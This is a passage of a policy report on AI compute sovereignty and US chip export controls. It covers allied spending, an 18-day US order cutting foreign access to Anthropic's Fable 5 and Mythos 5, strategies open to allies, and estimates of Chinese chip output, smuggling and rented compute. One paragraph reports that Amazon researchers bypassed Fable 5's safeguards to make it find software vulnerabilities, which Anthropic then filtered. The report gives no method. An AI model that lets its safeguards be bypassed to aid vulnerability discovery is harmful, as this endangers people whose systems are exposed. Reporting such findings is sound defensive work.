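| European Union | More than €10 billion sought for "gigafactories", about €1 billion committed | About 100,000 per site in the 2025 plan, now for up to seven sites | Bidding opened in July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | More than £1 billion for public AI computing, up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh | 5,448 in Isambard-AI; 20 times the 2025 public capacity planned by 2030 | Isambard-AI open since July 2025 |
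| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion for chips and AI through fiscal 2030; total support for the chipmaker Rapidus to reach about ¥2.9 trillion | 6,128 in ABCI 3.0, a public AI supercomputer | Rapidus made prototype transistors in 2025 and plans volume production in 2027 |
| South Korea | ₩1.46 trillion for GPUs in 2025, about ₩10 trillion for AI in 2026 | More than 260,000 announced with Nvidia, about 50,000 of them for public projects | Government contracted for about 13,000 in 2025 |
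| Canada | C$2 billion over five years from 2024, about C$0.9 billion more in the 2025 budget | No national target | Subsidies to companies under way, large public supercomputer still to come |
| India | ₹104 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years | 38,000 by late 2025, another 20,000 announced in February 2026 | Start-ups and researchers rent chips at subsidised prices |

The EU has the most ambitious plan for public data centres. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, large sites for training advanced AI models. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) gives the EU's planned investment as €10 billion. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that this public money includes matching funds from member states, and that the Commission hopes private investors will add another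 €20 billion. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the amount actually committed at only about €1 billion.

If all €30 billion arrives, each site will have about €4.3 billion. At $30,000 a chip, near the top of the range for an H200, 100,000 chips would cost about €2.6 billion. That would leave €1.7 billion for buildings, networking and power connections, which is tight. Newer chips cost more and would leave even less. The whole €30 billion is about 5 percent of what the Institute for Progress expects the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 alone.

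The Commission also wants two new laws. One, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to help at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. The other would revise the Chips Act of 2023, which set a goal of 20 percent of the world chip market by 2030. The EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast a share of only 11.7 percent. A larger share might not help with AI, because TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, one of the main projects under the act, will make chips for cars and industry on processes too old for leading AI processors.

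Britain has concentrated on public research machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol supplied most of the country's public AI capacity in 2025, so 20 times that capacity would be roughly 100,000 H100s, about the size of one gigafactory. Isambard-AI is much too small for frontier training. Running nothing else at 40 percent of peak speed, it would need about a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights, compared with four months for JUPITER.

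Japan is the only one of the six with a new national company trying to make leading-edge processors. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is building a plant in Hokkaido for 2-nanometre chips. It relies on technology from IBM and lithography machines from ASML, so American export law would cover an AI chip from the plant, whoever designed it. Rapidus could protect Japan against the loss of TSMC's factories in a war over Taiwan, but it would do little to reduce Japan's dependence on American permission.

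South Korea starts from a stronger position because it has Samsung and SK Hynix for memory, and young companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI that design AI chips. The government has also backed a contest to build a national AI model. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's leading internet company, from the contest because officials decided that its entry, which used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model, was not original enough.

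A subsidy can help a domestic AI developer get computing power at home but still leave a foreign company running it. The Canadian government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto developer of AI models, to help it buy computing power in Canada. Cohere chose a new data centre in Ontario run by CoreWeave, an American company subject to American law.

India, a partner without a defence treaty, has kept more control over the operators and spent less. Its government mostly subsidises chip rental instead of owning the chips. Indian start-ups and researchers rent them from approved companies, most of them Indian, at an average of less than a dollar per GPU-hour. This spreads a small budget widely, but most of the chips are American, and India was in the middle group under the Diffusion Rule.

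### When Washington restricted a model

None of these machines gives a government access to a closed AI model, because the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on servers it chooses. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to cut foreigners off from two such models. The dates and terms come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

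- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity.
- 12 June: The US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.
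- 26 June: The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
- 30 June: The government lifted the controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

The licence requirement lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that ended it. Companies no longer needed a licence for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, or for a "deemed export" (releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States). The requirement is hard to reconcile with BIS's older view that letting foreign customers use software on American servers is not an export if they cannot download it.

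The government's letter of 12 June did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company has an interest in playing down the danger. But however serious the danger was, Canada, Japan and Germany lost access because of a suspected flaw in an American product, and nothing they did could have prevented it.

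Close relations did not protect Britain's access either. Its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

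The European Commission said that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the episode showed Europe's need for "technological sovereignty" and called for quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence, according to China Daily (2026). European experts quoted by The Decoder called the episode a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do. According to the article, the main obstacles are that European AI companies have fallen behind and that there are too few large data centres and power plants.

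The practical damage was probably small, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few organisations could have relied on it yet. Access to Mythos was a more lasting problem. In May, after talks involving the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Japan's three largest banks expected to receive an earlier version within weeks (FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic's restricted AI cybersecurity model*). On 2 June they and British banks were still waiting, and OpenAI was offering them its own model, according to Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026).

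The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until about September to test Mythos 5, although American law had stopped requiring a licence more than two months earlier (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). An ally can therefore be legally free to use a model and still have to wait for a decision by the developer, which may consult Washington first. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

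A future order might harm the United States less. In June, American customers lost access to the models too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build these controls, the government could cut off only foreign nationals and keep the restriction in place for longer.

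### Buying American and asking for guarantees

Allied governments now have to decide which kind of interruption to prepare for. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, while a ban on spare parts might take months to affect a data centre.

Most allies buy American chips and try to make the supply more secure. The best argument for buying American chips is that no other option gives allies as much computing power as soon. South Korea's deal with Nvidia covers nearly as many chips as Qatar's agreement with the Commerce Department, and Korean companies will pay for most of them. The United States also has commercial and strategic reasons to keep allies supplied.

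A guarantee of access protects an ally only as long as the government that gave it honors it. The members of Pax Silica promise only to "endeavor" to provide access. Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement covering AI in September 2025, but by December the United States had suspended it over unrelated trade disputes. The Trump administration has also changed its rules on chips several times in less than two years.

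An ally could ask for a guarantee of several months' notice before any new restriction, and of continued repairs and software updates for chips already installed. It could also keep spare parts at home. For models, it could ask a developer to keep a copy of the weights in a data centre on the ally's territory, run by the ally's own operator. The November 2026 rule made this legally easier by removing the general licence requirement for exporting weights. But developers guard their best weights closely, and the June 2026 order suggests that Washington could still intervene.

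### Building a domestic stack

Only a country with its own chips, data centres and models could do without foreign permission altogether. Supporters of this strategy can also point out that skills take decades to build and that a country that never starts will have no alternative later. Japan once led the world in chipmaking but has had to turn to IBM for the technology it needs to return to the field.

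The cost is very high, though. Rapidus's planned public support comes to less than $20 billion, while TSMC, which has decades of experience and the world's leading customers, intends to invest $165 billion in Arizona alone. Rapidus also has to persuade chip designers to trust a new supplier. Even if it succeeds, it will still need Dutch lithography machines, American design software and memory from South Korea or Micron. A state that wanted to avoid American law entirely would also have to replace the American tools in its factories. Even China, which has far more money and a much larger home market, finds this difficult.

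A government can get part of the benefit much more cheaply by securing computing power only for its essential services. The chips for a thousand servers, each with eight H200s at $30,000 apiece, would cost $240 million, not counting buildings, networking and electricity. Each server could hold a model such as DeepSeek's V3, and together they could keep hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces supplied with a reasonably good AI model if an American company withdrew its service. The chips would still be American, but they would already be in the country. Most of the states in the table could afford this, though it would not make them leaders in AI and the model would fall behind the best ones.

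Officials should test whether local staff can run such a reserve without the supplier's help, because local ownership of a data centre gives less control if only a foreign engineer can restart it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty largely as this kind of operational control, within the limits of local power, cooling and networks.

### Pooling with other middle powers

Countries that cannot afford a frontier data centre alone could share one. More than 30 countries already do this on a smaller scale through EuroHPC, whose JUPITER supercomputer no single university or small state could have bought on its own. Pooling demand also gives buyers more bargaining power with Nvidia and gives European or Canadian developers a larger market for their models.

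Private companies are pooling money too. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the French AI model developer, and became its largest shareholder. Intelligence agencies in France and Germany are now working with European AI companies, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

Sharing a data centre is difficult because every partner wants it at home. The EU received 76 proposals from 16 member states when it first asked for ideas for AI gigafactories, and it has since raised the number of sites from five to seven. The money per site has barely changed, so the increase will put gigafactories in more countries without making them bigger. Spreading chips across more sites suits companies that want to run models close to their customers, but it is less suitable for training a frontier model, since seven centres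 of 100,000 chips cannot easily do the work of one with 700,000.

Partners also have to trust the host, because in an emergency a German or French government might give its own army and companies priority over a Portuguese customer. The members could agree in advance on shares of the machine's time that the host may not change. EuroHPC already divides access among those who pay. Such an agreement would deal with rivalry between members, but they would still buy their chips from the same American company.

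### Using a chokepoint as leverage

Some allies make chips and tools that the United States needs. Nvidia depends on Taiwan's TSMC, South Korean memory and machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. An ally could agree to keep supplying the United States only if it receives chips and AI models on fair terms. The argument for this is that it gives the United States a reason to keep its promise to supply them, which a signed declaration does not.

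Since 2023 the EU's anti-coercion instrument has let it restrict exports, among other measures, when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policies. A qualified majority of member states has to agree that there is coercion. The order against Anthropic would have been a poor case for using the law, because Washington was not demanding anything from Europe. The American threats over ASML's sales to China fit the law much better.

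Carrying out the threat would hurt the ally at least as much as the United States. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing machines at TSMC's or Intel's plants in Arizona, fewer chips would reach Europe too. Washington could also respond by withholding the American parts that ASML needs. South Korea could do damage faster by withholding memory chips, since Nvidia would run short within months, but SK Hynix would lose its best customer. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence, and Taiwan depends on American support even more.

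Chokepoints are therefore more useful in quiet negotiation than as an open threat. If the Dutch government agrees to restrict sales of a tool to China, it could ask for a written exemption from future chip controls in return. So far, allies have mostly given up sales to China without getting such a promise. They would also do better negotiating together, because Washington can pressure The Hague or Seoul alone more easily than both at once.

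### Keeping Chinese options open

An ally can also keep the option of using Chinese technology. Chinese open-weight models run on chips the ally already owns, and they are capable enough to be useful. In Anthropic's own tests after the June order, Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities that had worried the US government in Fable 5. Showing interest in Chinese suppliers can also bring a better American offer, as Malaysia and Egypt found with Huawei.

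Huawei's chips are scarce and carry risks under American law. A treaty ally that bought them in large numbers would risk its access to Nvidia's much larger supply. It would also replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China, which has already put pressure on Japan and the Netherlands.

Chinese models carry smaller risks. A government that runs one on its own servers need not send any data to China. But it cannot fully check the weights for hidden flaws, and some models repeat Chinese censorship on subjects such as Taiwan. A government may also reject Chinese parts in a model it wants to call its own, as South Korea's decision on Naver shows. An ally with its own servers can best use a Chinese model as a spare, tested in advance and kept beside a European or American open-weight model that can take over the same tasks.

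## What the controls have done to the distribution of computing power

About 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. This gap fits the American aim of staying far ahead, but it does not show how much the controls contributed, because American companies also spend far more on data centres than Chinese companies do, and Beijing has kept some American chips out.

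### Who has the chips

Both shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises an October 2026 estimate based on customs records and domestic production. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent or so went to all other countries, allied or not.

Researchers can also count individual clusters from company announcements and other public sources. In one such dataset, the United States had about 75 percent of known computing performance in 2025, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses these data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

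In 2025 Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford instead counted the cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area) where the leading providers offered AI chips for rent. They found 132 in about 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. China does much better on this measure because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000.

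American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives the most lopsided figure, attributing 96 percent of computing capacity to American firms. But it classifies chips by the nationality of their designer, so an Nvidia chip in Shenzhen counts as American.

| What the measure counts | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
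| Where known large clusters stood in 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about 10% |
| Nationality of the cloud provider, by region, 2025 | 87 regions | 39 regions | 6 regions |
| Nationality of the chip designer, late 2025 (American Action Forum) | 96% | most of the rest | very little |

The first measure is the most useful for judging the controls, which are meant to determine where chips go. But a chip's location is weak evidence of who controls it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are in allied countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate about 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. The share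 of computing power under allied control is therefore probably much smaller than the share on allied soil.

The company that owns a chip is also not always the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to own very little computing power.

These shares can change quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if a country bought the same amount of computing power two years in a row, its share of the total sold would fall by 60 percent.

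### How much each side produces

In the most widely quoted comparison of production, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecast that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The American figure counts chips designed by American companies, wherever they are made.

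The think tank reached the American figure in three steps:

1. It estimated from Nvidia's revenue and average prices that the company made the equivalent of 2.31 million B300s in 2025, bringing the total in use to about 3.34 million.
2. It assumed that this total would grow 2.3 times in 2026, which requires 4.34 million more.
3. It divided by 0.63, Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, to add the other American designers.

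The result depends on Nvidia continuing to grow and on the other companies getting as much performance from each unit of packaging as Nvidia does. The Huawei range comes from forecasts by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, based mostly on factory capacity.

The Institute for Progress compares chips by total processing performance (TPP). By its figures, a B300 equals about 3.8 H100s or five of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. This overstates the B300's advantage because the chip's TPP is highest in 4-bit arithmetic, which neither the H100 nor the 910C supports. In 8-bit arithmetic, which developers use more often for training, a B300 equals about 2.3 H100s.

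The size of the American lead in new computing power depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic used. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the United States would obtain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if everyone worked in 8-bit arithmetic, and 49 times as much if American companies made full use of 4-bit. Both figures assume no exports to China and no smuggling.

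Epoch AI published a rival estimate in September 2026, with more of the year's data. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year, worth 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100s. The two estimates look further apart than they are, because Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone:

| Estimate for 2026, in B300 equivalents | Huawei | Compared with | Huawei's output as a share |
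|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 | 6.89 million, all American designers | 0.9 to 2.3% |
| The same forecast, Nvidia only | 62,000 to 160,000 | 4.34 million | 1.4 to 3.7% |
| Epoch AI, converted at 3.8 H100s to a B300 | about 230,000 | about 6.1 million, Nvidia only | 3.8% |

Huawei has therefore probably done better than the Institute for Progress expected, but so has Nvidia. Other Chinese designers together produce perhaps half as much as Huawei, though the evidence for that is limited.

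The estimates differ most on what limits Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argued that SMIC would soon have more than enough factory capacity, since 20,000 wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend dies. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI considers the tighter limit. It estimates that only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that China can also make, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

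CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* made the more generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still concluded that quantity could not make up for their lower quality. Huawei, however, expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If it sold 1.5 million chips, that would be only $8,000 each, so either many of its chips are cheap or Epoch AI's count is too high.

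The largest Huawei data centre that Epoch AI has examined, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases the estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures.

### Diverted and rented chips

Customs records and factory estimates leave out some of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Some chips reach China in violation of American controls, and Chinese customers rent others that stay abroad.

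Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of the computing power in the country. To reach these figures, the researchers added up chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They also separately estimated sales in the Chinese grey market from the number of sellers and the size of their deals.

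The two methods gave fairly close medians, about 530,000 and 700,000. But the first depends heavily on a guess that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diversion, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. It also depends on two cases, the alleged schemes involving Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents in public allegations. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 GPUs it reportedly imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites, and the missing chips may not be in China.

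Other estimates overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) gave a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk analyst later estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but trading partners' statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they record goods that pass through a third country.

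Rented computing power is harder to estimate because no chip crosses a border. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper end seems implausible because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100 equivalents in total, including smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. A second ChinaTalk analyst got 2.8 million by estimating demand, but described the method as partly guesswork and already knew the first result.

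*China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites two narrower estimates. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, thinks overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule required licences for large rentals, the Institute for Progress had expected the rented amount to grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If one million is 30 percent of the total, the total is about 3.3 million, which is reasonably close to ChinaTalk's figure.

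If chips in China make up 10 percent of the world's computing power, and Chinese companies rent 30 percent of the computing power they use from abroad, they use roughly 14 percent of the world total. Counting only the chips located in China therefore understates their access.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

American officials ultimately care about what China can do with the chips, and the gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the leading Chinese models trailed the American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and early 2026, with a range of four to 14 months. In Stanford University's AI Index, which uses ratings from people who compare two anonymous answers, the American lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, and was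 2.7 percent in March 2026.

The ratings probably understate the difference, because users often can't tell which of two good answers to an ordinary question came from the stronger model. A lag measured in months is easier to interpret, but it does not isolate the effect of the controls.

Chinese developers already had chips when the controls began. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built two data centres by then, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time. Nvidia could also sell slightly weakened chips to China until October 2023. Models released in 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what a developer could do under the full restrictions.

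Chinese developers can also learn from American models. Feith accuses them of large-scale "distillation", which means systematically questioning a model and training a competitor on its answers. To the extent that this works, a developer can stay close behind the leader without matching its hardware, but overtaking it would be harder.

A shortage of computing power may also limit how many customers a company can serve before it affects the quality of the company's best model. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Chinese prices are low and many Chinese models are free to download, so revenue is also a poor measure of computing power.

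According to CNBC, Tao reports that the gap could widen through 2027 as Chinese developers lose access to Nvidia chips and American companies try to prevent distillation. One Chinese industry expert told Tao that the gap at the top could last "for quite some time", but thought China could match or beat the United States in making useful models cheap.

### What Chinese companies have said since November

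Chinese companies were unusually direct about the rule on remote access. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably make the company's next models take longer to train, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The next day, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres.

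Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. The chipmaker SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity. An analyst at Maybank expects large companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, because they invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from these rivals.

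Tencent's and Alibaba's statements are more credible because they were unwelcome news for shareholders, though a company can also use a shortage to excuse slow progress. Both statements are forecasts made within days of the rule. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing business was still growing in the previous quarter. Its revenue rose 53 percent from a year earlier, and Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent.

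The move to Chinese chips had begun well before November. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has since become the leading source of computing power in China by rated performance. That measure favours Huawei because it doesn't account for the company's weak software.

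The rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories and packaging companies. Biren, a Shanghai designer, said it had already replaced the affected components and services with Chinese ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). But shares in Biren and two other designers fell to their lowest level since listing before recovering slightly.

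### Do the controls bind, or do they speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's small output, the waiting lists and the smuggling. Few companies would pay extra for smuggled Nvidia chips if they could get enough good Chinese ones.

The other reading is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and starting to train new ones. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. That is hard to accept as a claim about quantity, given the production estimates and the year-long waits.

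The controls can leave Chinese companies short of chips for several years and also lead them to stop needing American ones sooner. American Action Forum compares the controls to the Western technology embargo on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, which delayed its targets without stopping them. The open questions are how long the delay lasts and whether China would have built its own industry just as quickly without the controls. Beijing's policy of self-reliance is older than the controls, so they are not necessarily the cause of growth in Huawei's sales.

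Some of that growth also relied on foreign components. Besides the TSMC dies, a teardown of the Ascend 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before the American restrictions, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out this year.

That makes 2027 a good test of the controls. If they are limiting Huawei, its output should stall or fall once it uses up its foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei would produce the equivalent of only about a million H100s a year by 2028. If it produces several times as much, and teardowns find only Chinese parts, China is replacing foreign parts much faster than supporters of the controls believe.

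Training models is another test of Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. The claim is possible in theory. If each chip had half the peak speed of an H100 and ran at 40 percent of that peak, the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, though Chinese chips may run well below that rate in practice. Repeated training runs by several companies, with published details of time and failures, would be much better evidence than one announcement.

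Neither government lets Chinese companies choose freely between American and Chinese chips, so their preferences cannot be tested directly. The 10 million reported orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 suggest that many buyers still prefer Nvidia, even when they can get only a workstation card.

### Effects on allied states

The clearest losses so far are in data centres built for Chinese customers. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance, according to Kok and colleagues, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. These are early reports from one region, and nobody appears to have published a count of the projects the controls have delayed or cancelled in allied countries.

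Such a count would be difficult because data centres are often late for other reasons. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled the returns on data centre investment and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. If a German project opens two years late, the grid connection is a more likely cause than American export rules.

It is also uncertain how many sales allied companies have lost because of the controls. At first the controls increased some companies' sales to China, because Chinese factories bought tools early in case they lost access. In 2024 several American and allied toolmakers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue there, according to the Institute for Progress. Korean memory makers sold China a large stock of HBM before the ban. Later falls in sales, such as ASML's, may therefore be partly due to the end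 of stockpiling. The larger losses that companies warn about are forecasts of what the MATCH Act would do.

Higher prices are the most visible change, but they are also the hardest to attribute to the controls. CNAS reports that some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. It attributes the shortage behind these increases to demand from AI companies and to cautious manufacturers, which cut investment in 2023 and 2024 after building too much capacity following the pandemic. Buyers in Japan or Canada would face that shortage even without export controls.

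The controls may have helped allied buyers. The Institute for Progress assumes that America's partners get a quarter of the American chips that do not go to China, or about 1.7 million B300 equivalents in 2026. In one scenario, Washington allows sales of a Blackwell chip, China buys 28 percent of American output and manufacturers cannot make more. The partners would then lose about 480,000 B300 equivalents. The benefit to allies disappears if manufacturers can expand production to meet Chinese demand.

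Computing power is also lost if neither side uses the chips. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong took up factory capacity and memory that could have gone to other customers.

### Separating the controls from the chip shortage

Export controls on China should make a chip more expensive there than elsewhere, whereas a worldwide shortage raises its price everywhere. The gap between prices inside and outside China is therefore a better sign of the controls' effect than the Chinese price alone. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers in mainland China paid $880,000 for an eight-H200 server in October 2026, compared with $400,000 to $500,000 on the international market in May 2025. But prices outside China have risen since May 2025, and Beijing's own import limits account for part of the Chinese premium. A proper comparison would need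 prices for the same server on the same date inside and outside China.

Researchers could also compare countries before and after a rule. If deliveries to Malaysia and Thailand fall in 2027 while deliveries to similar countries without the new licence requirement keep growing, the requirement is a likely cause. It took effect less than a month ago, so there is too little data to try this yet.

For some effects there is no good measurement at all:

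- **Use.** Estimates count chips, but an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. China's data centres may differ widely from American ones in how much work they get out of each chip.
- **Purchases that never happened.** A buyer who expects a refusal may not apply for a licence, so BIS's records miss that buyer.
- **Military benefit.** No public estimate shows how much computing power the Chinese military has, or how much less it has because of the controls.
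- **The counterfactual.** Nobody can observe how fast Huawei or SMIC would have grown if American chips had stayed on sale.

The November rule requires existing data centres to apply for licences by mid-February, and their applications should give BIS its first systematic count of large rentals. Outsiders will learn the number only if BIS or Congress publishes it, as Mast did with the chip licences in November.
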